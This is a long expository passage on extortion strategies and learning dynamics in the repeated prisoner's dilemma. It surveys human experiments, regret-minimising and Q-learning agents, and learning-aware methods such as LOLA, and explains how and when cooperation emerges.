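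This argument holds only if Ann keeps her strategy however many points she loses. If Ben always defects, he loses 10/11 of a point a round compared with giving in, and she loses three times as much. If that persuades her to trade honestly, he gains 12/11 of a point in every later round compared with giving in. If points in all rounds count equally, refusing for 50 rounds therefore leaves him better off as long as at least 42 rounds of honest trade follow. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing. A partner who sees that Ann chose her strategy and might change it has a reason to refuse that a naive learner lacks.

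Extortion also fails when both players try it, which is why it does so badly in large populations.

### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg with computer programs for 60 rounds. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their partner was a program. The strong extortioner made the threefold demand described above, with φ = 1/13, so it never forgave a defection. The mild extortioner demanded 1.5 times its partner's surplus. Two generous programs instead lost more than their partner whenever mutual cooperation failed.

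Each point was worth 10 cents. The table converts each program's earnings back into points and compares them with what the program would have averaged over a long match with someone who always cooperated.

| Program | If the partner always cooperates | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3.73 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion | 3.31 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | 3 | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 2.37 |

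The extortioners outscored the students they played, as is mathematically guaranteed in a long enough game, but earned less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortioners and 68% with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in thirty facing a generous program.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment. Cooperating 10% less often cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the strong extortioner 2.9 cents, and more than half of the students reported that concern for equality had affected their choices. The researchers doubt that the students ran out of time to learn, because the generous programs offered similar financial incentives and students did learn to cooperate with them. But the comparison isn't quite even, because a generous program answered every cooperative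 move with cooperation, while the strong extortioner did so only 54% or 69% of the time, which makes the benefit of cooperating harder to notice.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested both explanations with the same strong extortioner and strong generous program. They assigned 256 students to eight groups of 32, varying the program, the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether the students knew their partner was a computer.

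| What students knew | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Not told it was a computer | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| Told it was a computer | No significant difference | Extortion earned more, 2.94 to 2.26 |

In the long game with a known computer, students' cooperation with the extortion program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Half of the extortion programs averaged more than 3 over the whole match. As a group, they averaged 3.13 in the last 60 rounds, so by then they were exploiting their partners in the strict sense, though they fell well short of 3.73. The generous program's partners cooperated almost as much, but it earned less because it forgave so many of their defections.

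People therefore gave in only when they had enough time and knew they were facing a machine. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from machines than from other people. But a purely selfish student might behave the same way, because there is little point in trying to teach a program that can't change its strategy. The experiment can't separate these motives, because no one faced a person they knew was committed to a fixed strategy.

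### When people do the extorting

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of people played each other for 49 rounds. Some pairs played an ordinary game. In others, either one named player or whichever player got far enough ahead could win a €10 bonus for earning at least 10% more than their partner. The bonus was about as much as a typical player earned from the whole game.

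Players cooperated in 55% of rounds without a bonus and 35% with one, and average earnings fell from 23 to 19 cents a round. Without the bonus, some players seemed to follow a generous strategy, and none of the others seemed to be extorting their partners. With the bonus, some winners behaved like extortioners. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players did without the bonus, and earned more in total only because of the bonus. Their partners often punished them by defecting, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative towards the end.

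The evidence for extortion as such is indirect. Becks and Milinski identified extortioners after the fact, by selecting players who met certain criteria and checking whether their payoffs rose with the partner's cooperation in the pattern expected of extortion. They acknowledge they can't formally prove strict extortion in the version where either player could win. The experiment shows more clearly that a reward for finishing ahead can keep a player stubborn when the game's payoffs alone wouldn't.

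Extortion is easier for people to work out in a trust game, which D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) used in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*. One player chooses whether to trust the other, and does best by trusting a partner who is likely enough to cooperate. The partner can therefore extort by cooperating a fixed share of the time. In their version, trust is worthwhile when that share is above 25%.

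Subjects met a new partner each round. Depending on the condition, the trusting player saw either how often the partner had cooperated so far or only the partner's last move. When the frequency was visible, 34% of the potential extortioners earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. In a variant where subjects submitted their strategies in advance and the trusting player could respond to the partner's chosen probability of cooperating, 59% earned more than that. When only the last move was visible, none did in either version.

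This is because a single defection is little evidence of how often someone cooperates. If Ann sees only Ben's last move, she has to respond to every defection, because if she tolerated one, he could defect every time. If she can see his rate of cooperation, she can accept 75% and stop trusting him at 70%. That gives him a reason to stay at 75%, which was the most common extortionate choice in this condition. Better records, which protected honest traders from cheats in earlier examples, here let a player claim more than an equal share in a stable way.

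### Strategies that make greed expensive

Ben can also answer extortion by fixing his own strategy before Ann fixes hers. The "unbending" strategies of Chen and Fu make an extortioner's score fall as she demands a larger share. One group of them consists of generous strategies that always cooperate after the partner has cooperated. For example, Ben can cooperate with probability

(1, 1/8, 1, 1/4)

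after CC, CD, DC and DD, now with his own move first. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this ensures that Ann falls short of 3 by exactly half as much as he does:

3 − Ann's average = ½ × (3 − Ben's average).

If Ann is an extortioner, her strategy imposes a second equation on the same two scores, and only one pair of scores satisfies both.

| Ann's demand, χ | Ann's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|
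| Just above 1 | Just under 3 | Just under 3 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

Ann still outscores Ben, but demanding more lowers her own score, so she does best by demanding as little as possible. Ben's vector also passes Akin's test by a comfortable margin, so no other strategy, extortionate or not, would let her average more than 3.

His protection leaves him worse off if Ann really can't change. Against the threefold extortioner he gets 1.40, when he could have had 1.91 by giving in. So each player would like the other to adapt. Chen and Fu model this as a difference in how fast the players adjust. If only the extortioner adjusts, she moves towards an equal split, and if only her partner adjusts, he moves towards giving in. Chen and Fu find that when both adjust, the partner can still enforce fairness as long as he stays partly unbending.

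Win-stay, lose-shift retaliates, but it is unbending only if T + S is less than 2P. The usual payoffs don't meet this condition, and an extortioner earns more from a win-stay, lose-shift partner by demanding more. She averages about 2 when she demands barely more than an equal split and 2.36 when she demands a surplus three times her partner's.

This condition means that a round in which one player defects and the other cooperates gives the pair a lower total payoff than mutual defection. The usual payoffs don't meet it, because 5 + 0 is more than 2. Chen and Fu give an example that does, with T, R, P and S equal to 2, 1, 0 and −3. An extortionate strategy still enforces its equation with these payoffs, but both surpluses can now be negative, in which case the extortioner loses more than her partner. Against win-stay, lose-shift, an extortioner demanding a threefold surplus averages −0.52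 and her partner −0.17. If both had always defected, each would have got 0. A player can count on finishing level or ahead with an extortionate strategy only if T + S is at least 2P.

### Learners that minimise regret

Press and Dyson's evolutionary player looks for a better strategy against Ann's fixed strategy. Many learning algorithms instead look for a better move given Ann's moves, and this difference changes how she can exploit them.

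A learner's regret compares its total with what it would have earned by repeating its best single move, while the partner's moves stayed exactly as they were:

regret = best total from one repeated move − actual total.

A no-regret algorithm keeps this gap growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret falls towards zero whatever moves the partner makes. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a learner ends up defecting almost all the time. Compared with defecting, cooperating earns Ben 2 points less if Ann cooperates and 1 point less if she defects. If he cooperates *m* times, his regret is therefore at least *m*, so he can keep his average regret near zero only by hardly ever cooperating.

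Regret can mislead Ben badly when Ann plays tit-for-tat. If he cooperates for 100 rounds, she does too, and he earns 300. Defecting against those same moves would have earned him 500, so his regret is 200. This calculation leaves out that Ann would have stopped cooperating if he had defected. If he defects for all 100 rounds, his regret is zero, but he earns only 104.

Ann can't extort this learner. She can get up to 5 in each of the few rounds when he cooperates, but no more than 1 in any other, so her long-run average can't exceed 1. When she uses threefold extortion, they both average 1. Ben avoids exploitation, but he also loses the gains from cooperating with every partner who would have retaliated.

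### Leading a no-regret learner

In other games, a no-regret learner is much easier to lead. The Stackelberg value is the most that the other player, the "optimizer", could earn in a single round by publicly committing to a mixture of moves and letting the learner respond. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare the optimizer's gains to this value. They assume none of the learner's moves has an alternative that always does at least as well, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma but not the game between a seller and her customers.

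In that game, customers place large orders as long as they expect good stock more than half the time. If Ann sends good stock just over half the time, her average rises from 2 to almost 2.5, because a large order earns her 3 whenever she sends rubbish, and the customer's falls from 3 to about 1.5. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, so Ann can do this to Ben if he is one. They also prove that she can't exceed that value in the long run if the learner has only two moves, as Ben does here.

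With three moves, she sometimes can. Many common algorithms are "mean-based", meaning roughly that they play whichever move would have earned the most so far. Deng and colleagues give a game in which this habit hurts the learner. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Ann wants Ben to play Right while she plays Bottom. If she commits to Bottom more than half the time, he prefers Middle and she gets −2. If she plays Bottom half the time or less, she can't average more than 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

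Suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the small payoff for Left is 0.01. Ann plays Top for the first 500 rounds, and Ben learns to play Left. Over those rounds, Left would have earned him 5 in total, Right 0 and Middle −500. Ann then switches to Bottom, and within a few rounds Right has the highest total. Middle is now the better reply in every round, but its total takes all of the remaining 500 rounds to recover from −500. Ben therefore keeps playing Right until the end, and Ann earns nearly 990 points, an average of almost 1 a round.

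A stricter standard, low swap regret, would have protected Ben. Swap regret measures, for each move separately, how much more the learner would have earned by replacing it with another move in every round when he played it. Almost every time Ben played Right, Ann was playing Bottom and Middle would have earned him 1 more, so his swap regret is large. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret vanishes, no optimizer can get more than the Stackelberg value from him in the long run. The two standards coincide when the learner has only two moves, so this trick works only if he has at least three.

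Low swap regret stops Ann from gaining more than she could by committing to a strategy first, but learning may still not be Ben's best choice. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) study when neither of two low-swap-regret learners would gain by switching algorithms. In almost every game without an equilibrium in which both players avoid randomizing, at least one learner would gain substantially by committing first instead. Even when such an equilibrium exists, a learner may gain by switching. Two learners in the seller's game would settle on rubbish and small orders, for 1 each, although Ann could get 2.5 by committing first. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither would gain by switching, since each faces a partner who defects regardless.

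To lead, Ann also has to know Ben's payoffs so she can work out which mixture will keep him ordering. If she doesn't know them, she has to experiment, and Ben may respond slowly. Brown and colleagues describe games in which she needs exponentially many rounds to find her best commitment against a mean-based learner, but can find it in a reasonable time against any learner with low swap regret, even though that learner is harder to manipulate.

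### Counting the partner's reactions

Policy regret corrects the mistake in the tit-for-tat example. It compares the learner's total with what the learner would have earned by following another policy from the start, taking into account how the partner would have reacted. Over 100 rounds with tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 300 and always defecting earns 104. If those are the only two policies on Ben's list, his policy regret is 196 if he always defects and zero if he always cooperates.

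To estimate these totals, he has to try each policy long enough to see how Ann responds, which runs into the obstacle that Powers and Shoham identified. He can end up with a policy regret of about 2 points for every remaining round if he experiments even once when Ann plays grim trigger, or if he doesn't experiment when she always cooperates.

Minimising policy regret also leaves Ben open to extortion. Against the threefold extortioner, he earns 1.91 by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting, so a learner that minimises policy regret learns to cooperate. The table compares long-run averages for this learner, an ordinary no-regret learner and a player who keeps to the unbending vector above, with Ben's average first in each pair.

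| Ann's strategy | Ben minimises ordinary regret | Ben minimises policy regret | Ben keeps to the unbending vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Threefold extortion | 1, 1 | 1.91, 3.73 | 1.40, 2.20 |
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.78, 1.89 |

If Ann's strategy is already settled, Ben does at least as well in every row by minimising policy regret as by either alternative. But if Ann chooses her strategy knowing how Ben will respond, she will extort him if he minimises policy regret, and with a higher demand she can keep his average barely above 1. If he plays the unbending vector instead, she can average at most 3, and she can get that by cooperating, which gives Ben 3 as well.

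## What happens when both agents learn

Extortion works when Ann keeps her strategy fixed while Ben adjusts his. Suppose instead that every few weeks, each of them slightly rewrites the clerk's instructions and keeps the change if it earns more against the other's current rule. Both are then naive learners, each adapting to a rule that the other will soon change.

### Two naive learners

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated 100,000 pairs of this kind. Cooperating reduced a player's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2, so T, R, P and S were 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each player started with a random memory-one strategy. At each learning step, a player shifted one of its probabilities by up to 0.1, calculated the new strategy's payoff against the partner's current strategy, and kept the change if the payoff was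 higher.

About 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation. A few settled into taking turns, and the great majority ended in mutual defection.

A formula in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) helps explain this. Suppose Ann responds only to Ben's last parcel, and let *r* be her chance of cooperating after a good parcel minus her chance after a bad one. In the long run, Ben gives up 1 for each extra good parcel he sends and gets back 2*r*, so he gains by cooperating more only if *r* is above 1/2. If Ann's two probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, that happens one time in eight, so most random partners teach each other to defect.

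Even if Ann does respond strongly enough, Ben learns to cooperate more after bad parcels as well as good ones, because the same calculation favours both. As he becomes more forgiving, his own *r* falls, and with it Ann's reason to cooperate. If both always defect, *r* is zero on each side and neither gains from a small change in strategy. In McAvoy and colleagues' simulations, selfish pairs that started from mutual defection never escaped it, however large the benefit of cooperation.

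### Learning for fairness and total payoff

McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with a rule that has two aims. Sometimes the learner accepts a change only if it raises the two players' combined payoff. At other times it accepts a change only if it narrows the gap between them. The chance that it goes by the combined payoff is

ω = exp(−(own payoff − partner's payoff)²/(2σ²)),

where σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. At σ = 0.1, the value used for this game, the learner always goes by the combined payoff when the players are level. It does so 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1, and 14% of the time when the gap is 0.2.

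Suppose Ann uses this rule, Ben learns selfishly, and both start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so Ann accepts changes that raise the total payoff, which means cooperating now and then. That puts her behind, so she begins to favour changes that close the gap. Pursuing these two aims tends to lead her to a strategy that cooperates much more with a cooperator than with a defector. Once her *r* is high enough, Ben's selfish learning leads him to cooperate too. Most pairs with one learner like Ann ended in mutual cooperation.

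The learner needs to value both fairness and the total payoff. When McAvoy and colleagues removed fairness, the learner tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. When they removed the total payoff, the two players' payoffs were equal but low. A learner that combined fairness with selfishness did about as badly as a purely selfish one.

They then let the learning rules compete, with the more successful rule spreading. The result depends on how long players learn before anyone compares their payoffs. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning wins, because players using the fairness rule have had time to make concessions but not to profit from them. With somewhat more steps, whichever rule is common enough prevails. After about 60, the fairness rule spreads even from a tiny minority. Players using it never outscore a selfish partner in an individual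 match, but they do well with partners of both kinds, while selfish learners do badly with each other.

These contests are a limited test of whether the rule can be exploited, because a selfish learner doesn't plan around its partner's rule. A partner who knew σ might hold a small permanent lead, much as Ben could stay just inside the threshold of Peysakhovich and Lerer's reward-based agent. McAvoy and colleagues also tuned σ separately for each game, though they report similar results with a single value of 0.25. In some other games, two selfish learners already reach an efficient outcome, so the fairness rule has no advantage and selfish learning can survive.

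In the Kiel and Hamburg experiment on extortion, people's learning also seemed closer to this rule than to pure selfishness. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that students cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds with either strong program. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortioner.

### Which strategies Q-learners can settle on

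The learners so far could calculate what an untried strategy would earn, but reinforcement-learning agents usually have to find out by trial and error. In Q-learning, the method that Russell and colleagues' agents used, an agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each move *a* in each situation *s*. The entry estimates the discounted total payoff from making that move now and the best-looking moves afterwards. A Q-learner that remembers one round has eight entries, two each for CC, CD, DC and DD.

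After each move, the agent compares the old entry with what has just happened and moves it part of the way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[payoff + *w* × (best entry in the next situation) − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose Ben's entry for defecting after CC is 20. He defects, earns 5 and moves to DC, where his higher entry is 10. At *w* = 0.9, the new estimate is 5 + 9 = 14, so with α = 0.1 the entry falls to 19.4. Ben usually makes the move with the higher entry, but with a small probability ε he picks a move at random. Without these random moves, he would stop updating the entries for situations he no longer reached.

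Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that a pair of strategies is stable for such learners if, in every situation, each player's prescribed move is strictly better than the other move, given how the partner plays.

Tit-for-tat fails that test at every discount factor. If Ben cooperated last week, a tit-for-tat partner is about to cooperate, whatever she did last week. Ben faces the same choice after CC as after CD, but tit-for-tat tells him to cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, and the two moves can't both be strictly best. If the players are patient, ignoring a defection is worth more than starting a feud, as it was for Ann when Ben also played tit-for-tat. A Q-learner that occasionally lands in CD will learn this and stop retaliating. Geng and colleagues conclude that tit-for-tat pushes its partner towards always cooperating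 if the future matters enough, and towards always defecting otherwise.

Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift can both pass. If exploration is very rare, each passes above the same discount factor as the one above which cooperating with it was a best response. The table uses the usual payoffs, those of McAvoy and colleagues, and those of a game in which a cooperator loses 1 and its partner gains 5.

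| Claim about two Q-learners | Condition | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 5, 4, 0, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat is stable | None | Never | Never | Never |
| Grim trigger is stable | *w* > (T − R)/(T − P) | *w* > 1/2 | *w* > 1/2 | *w* > 1/5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift is stable | *w* > (T − R)/(R − P) | Never | Never | *w* > 1/4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift is more robust than always defect | *w* > (T − R + P − S)/(R − P) | Never | Never | *w* > 1/2 |

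Grim trigger does worse in practice than the table suggests. Geng and colleagues found that it becomes unstable when the discount factor is high and exploration is rare but not absent. A rough calculation with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how this can happen. Suppose two grim-trigger players, Ann and Ben, are stuck in mutual defection, and Ann plays the wrong move by accident about once in a hundred rounds. If Ben keeps cooperating, he loses 1 point a round for about a hundred rounds, until Ann cooperates by accident. Both then cooperate until she defects by accident, and he gains 2 points a round for about a hundred rounds. A patient enough learner will find that it gains more than it loses this way, and will stop playing grim trigger.

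Geng and colleagues simulated Q-learners with payoffs of 5, 4, 0 and −1 and *w* = 0.999. The learners started at always defect and moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Always defecting is itself stable, but the learners left it by chance, because each update used a limited sample of recent play and an unusual sample could make cooperation look better than it was. In a related coordination game, learners switched to cooperation faster when the samples were smaller.

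### Learners that never stop exploring

Simulations often phase out exploration, which leaves the learners fixed in one pair of strategies. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) keep exploration constant. They have in mind pricing software, which must keep adapting to its market. In that setting, "cooperation" means keeping prices high at customers' expense. Learners that keep exploring also keep switching strategies, so Meylahn and Schäfer study what share of the time they cooperate.

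Their prediction rests on how easily a learner's estimates can change places. If both players always defect, a mistaken cooperation costs P − S. If both play win-stay, lose-shift, a defection gains T − R now and costs *w*(R − P) next round, because one round of mutual defection follows. When exploration is very rare, win-stay, lose-shift has the larger margin for error if

*w*(R − P) − (T − R) > P − S.

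This is the last condition in the table, and more exploration makes it harder to meet. With the usual payoffs, its left side is always below zero, so Q-learners should spend most of their time defecting, however much they value the future.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the full condition on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, in runs of 200 million rounds. Grim trigger almost never appeared. The condition scored 0.85 to 0.95 at separating mostly cooperative from mostly defecting cases, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The condition is a rule of thumb, not a theorem, and it became less accurate as the discount factor rose.

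More exploration can also help cooperation. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), defection also degrades the environment in which the players earn their payoffs. Moderate exploration weakened the players' settled preference for defecting, kept the environment in better condition and eliminated the defecting outcome. That benefit depends on a shared resource that the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma lacks.

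### Fast and slow learners

Wolfe and Plotkin studied a population of 2,500 selfish learners who all play each other. Each learner has a reactive strategy and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that most raises the learner's average payoff. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by half as much as it raises the partner's, so a partner rewards cooperation only if the partner's *r* is above 1/2, as before.

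When all the agents learned at the same rate, 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. It reached generous tit-for-tat and nearly full cooperation when the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average and everything else unchanged.

Both populations begin in the same way. Few of the random starting strategies reward cooperation, so everyone soon stops forgiving defections. From then on, an agent's *r* is almost the same as its chance of returning a good parcel. If everyone learns at the same speed, too many agents have stopped returning good parcels by this time for cooperation to be worthwhile. Slow learners haven't changed much, so those who started as strong reciprocators still are. If there are enough of them, cooperating benefits the fast learners, and they return to it.

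The population then grows more forgiving until *r* has fallen to 1/2, where sending one more good parcel gains a player exactly as much as it gives up. In this game, selfish learning can therefore end at a generous tit-for-tat strategy that a well-informed partner has no reason to exploit, but any more forgiveness would make exploitation pay.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

A naive learner misses part of the value of being responsive because it ignores how its behavior affects what its partner learns. A learning-aware agent takes this effect into account. If Ann makes her cooperation depend more on Ben's, she may gain nothing this week, but she changes what he learns.

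The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017. Let V_A and V_B be Ann's and Ben's payoffs, and suppose for simplicity that each strategy has one adjustable number, θ_A or θ_B. A naive Ann changes θ_A in proportion to ∂V_A/∂θ_A, the rate at which her payoff rises with her own number. LOLA assumes that Ben is about to take a naive step of β∂V_B/∂θ_B, where β is his learning rate, and adds a second term:

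∂V_A/∂θ_A + β × (∂V_A/∂θ_B) × (∂²V_B/∂θ_A∂θ_B).

The middle factor is how much Ann gains if Ben's number rises. The last is how much a change in her number affects the direction in which he learns. Take the game in which cooperating costs 1 and gives 2. If Ann's *r* is 0.3, each extra good parcel brings Ben 0.6 and costs him 1, so he learns to cooperate less. If she raises *r* to 0.7, each brings him 1.4, so he learns to cooperate more. With the added term, Ann's update takes this effect into account. Two LOLA agents learned to play something like tit-for-tat, where naive learners had ended up defecting.

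With LOLA, Ann looks only one or a few steps ahead in Ben's learning, so she prepares only for small changes in his strategy. If Ben keeps optimising for thousands of steps, he may find a reply she never considered and use it to exploit her. In its original form, LOLA also requires Ann to know Ben's payoffs and how he learns.

Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents with an improved version of LOLA and varied how many steps ahead the agents looked. The agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, they did badly because each had learned to extort, rather than always defect, and two extortioners get little from each other. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new naive learner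 against it, the agent extorted the learner.

The cause is the imaginary Ben that Ann practises on. He still resembles the real Ben after a few steps, when he is trying to shape her too and won't simply give in, but after many steps he has become a naive learner who is easy to shape.

*Best Response Shaping* (Milad Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces the look-ahead with an opponent, called the "detective", that tries to find the best response to the agent's current policy. The detective learns about the agent from how it would act in particular situations. The agent then adjusts its policy according to how the detective's response would change. In the Coin Game, a small grid-world dilemma, this agent held up better than earlier ones against an opponent that searched for its best moves.

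Training against a best responder removes the weakness that a patient optimiser could exploit in LOLA. It doesn't by itself favour an equal split, because a best responder will accept any terms that leave it even slightly better off than refusing. An equal split also requires something that makes demanding a larger share unprofitable.

### How two extortioners come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues propose that the missing pressure comes from other, equally capable agents. They tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the same game in which about 6% of McAvoy and colleagues' selfish pairs cooperated. Their learning-aware agents play many successive games with the same partner and try to maximise their total payoff, so they profit from changing how the partner plays in later games.

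1. When a learning-aware agent plays naive learners, it learns to extort them. It does so even if it starts out always defecting, because it finds that a conditional strategy can lead the partner to cooperate.
2. When two agents that have learned to extort then train against each other, both become cooperative.
3. When a group contains both naive and learning-aware agents, cooperation emerges among the learning-aware ones without any need to train them in stages.

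The second step is the surprising one, because two extortioners who keep their strategies average only P. A calculation with the threefold extortion vector and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why they don't stay there. Here, a "concession" means cooperating 10% of the time after mutual defection instead of never. The table gives long-run average payoffs, with Ben's first.

| | Ann makes no concession | Ann concedes |
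|---|---|---|
| **Ben makes no concession** | 1, 1 | 1.70, 1.23 |
| **Ben concedes** | 1.23, 1.70 | 1.73, 1.73 |

When two players both use extortionate strategies, each rewards the other for becoming more generous, so each does better by conceding, whether or not the other does. Their demands weaken as they respond to this incentive, and in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments they ended up cooperating.

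Learning-aware agents need naive learners in the group to start moving towards cooperation. When Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents only with each other, they stayed in mutual defection. Such agents don't visibly learn from one game to the next, so none of them could discover that a conditional strategy changes what a partner learns. In the mixed group, always defecting was no longer an equilibrium. Playing naive learners moved the agents from defection towards extortion, and playing each other moved them from extortion towards cooperation.

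Those first results came from exact payoff calculations on memory-one strategies. Meulemans and colleagues then reproduced them with neural networks that learned from sampled games. The networks had no direct information about who their opponents were and had to infer it from a long record of moves. As before, they extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, but defected if no naive learners took part.

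The choice of algorithm also affected the outcome. A naive learner updates from a whole batch of games at once, so any single move has only a small effect on what it learns. The new algorithm adds up those small effects. An earlier algorithm, M-FOS, gave too much weight to the current game, and the whole group ended up defecting when M-FOS used the same kind of network as the new algorithm.

The pattern also appeared in a two-player game where players share a river and earn rewards by picking apples. The apples grow faster if somebody spends time cleaning the river, and either player can briefly freeze the other. Learning-aware agents froze each other less than agents trained with other methods, and shared the cleaning more evenly. They left more of the cleaning to naive partners. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because the river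 was cleaner and there was less fighting.

### Learning the partner within a single game

Meulemans and colleagues' account needs two kinds of agent, one that learns quickly and one that watches it learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether one agent could fill both roles. A network trained on sequences can adapt to what it has seen so far without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Within a game, such an agent responds to its partner like a naive learner. Training changes its weights between games, and through this slower process the agent can learn to exploit a partner's quick adaptation.

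Each game lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one player whose five cooperation probabilities were random. The agent didn't know which kind of partner it had, so it had to judge from the moves.

Weis and colleagues trained the agents with two methods. Advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning method, makes a move more likely if it turned out better than expected. Predictive Policy Improvement, a new method, trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours the choice that does better. Agents trained by either method ended up cooperating with each other.

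To find out why, Weis and colleagues took the process apart.

They first trained an agent only against random memory-one players. It learned to recognise its partner's strategy during the game and to move towards the best response, as Ben would if he could probe without losing much and had a hundred weeks to use what he learned.

They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, just as Ann could extort a Ben who always looked for his best response. The extortioner trained by prediction earned about 0.9 a round, and the one trained by actor-critic about 1.25. Mutual cooperation yields 1, so only the second exploited its partner in the strict sense. Its method seems to be more complicated than ordinary extortion.

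Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during a game, and training then made the change last beyond that game. Agents trained with the predictive method kept cooperating. Those trained with actor-critic moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point.

The mixed pool combines these pressures. Early in training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on. When they found that a partner didn't reciprocate, they mostly defected.

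### Why knowing the partner's identity ended cooperation

Weis and colleagues repeated the training with one part removed at a time.

| Training partners | What the agent knows at the start | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agents and memory-one players | Nothing | Cooperation |
| Learning agents and memory-one players | Whether the partner is a learning agent and, if not, its full strategy | Mutual defection |
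| Learning agents only | Nothing | Mutual defection |

In the second row, which is the most relevant to how inference affects cooperation, agents with better information about their partners did worse. An agent that receives a memory-one player's strategy at the start can look up the best response without studying the player's moves. When it receives the label for a learning agent, it can use a separate policy for learners that doesn't need to respond to their moves. A partner that doesn't respond can't be shaped, so the two learners are in the same position as McAvoy and colleagues' selfish pairs at the start. Without the label, an agent can't ignore its partner's moves, because the partner may be a memory-one player whose strategy it has to discover.

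In the model of Kreps and colleagues, uncertainty supports cooperation because a selfish Ann imitates tit-for-tat in case Ben believes her. When both agents learn, uncertainty keeps them responsive, which gives each a reason to cooperate. This doesn't require anyone to be mistaken about anyone's motives.

The result also doesn't show that agents should hide their strategies, because the label identified a partner only as a learner, not how that learner would respond to a defection. As with Ann and Ben, knowing that a partner is self-interested is less useful than knowing whether it will retaliate. An experiment that revealed a learning partner's current strategy, and not just its category, would separate the effects of knowing each.

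The third row is a slightly less clean comparison because, for the predictive method, Weis and colleagues also used random moves as the early training data instead of games between memory-one players. Those agents therefore lost both the variety of partners and their first experience of players who respond to each other.

### How far the result goes

Weis and colleagues' agents were small networks, each with a memory of 128 numbers, and they played only the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers propose that the same process could work in large pretrained models, since these also adapt in context and train on varied material. The hypothesis is reasonable, and other researchers have tried shaping opponents with language models directly, but these experiments did not test it. Meulemans and colleagues' river game is better evidence that the general mechanism can work outside the prisoner's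 dilemma, though its agents could watch a partner learn over many games.

The fixed length of the games is a less obvious weakness. Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, and judged this long enough for networks of that size. But a more capable network could learn to count the rounds, and cooperation could then break down from the last round backwards. Ending the games at random would prevent this and also show whether cooperation depends on the networks' limited ability to notice when the game will end.

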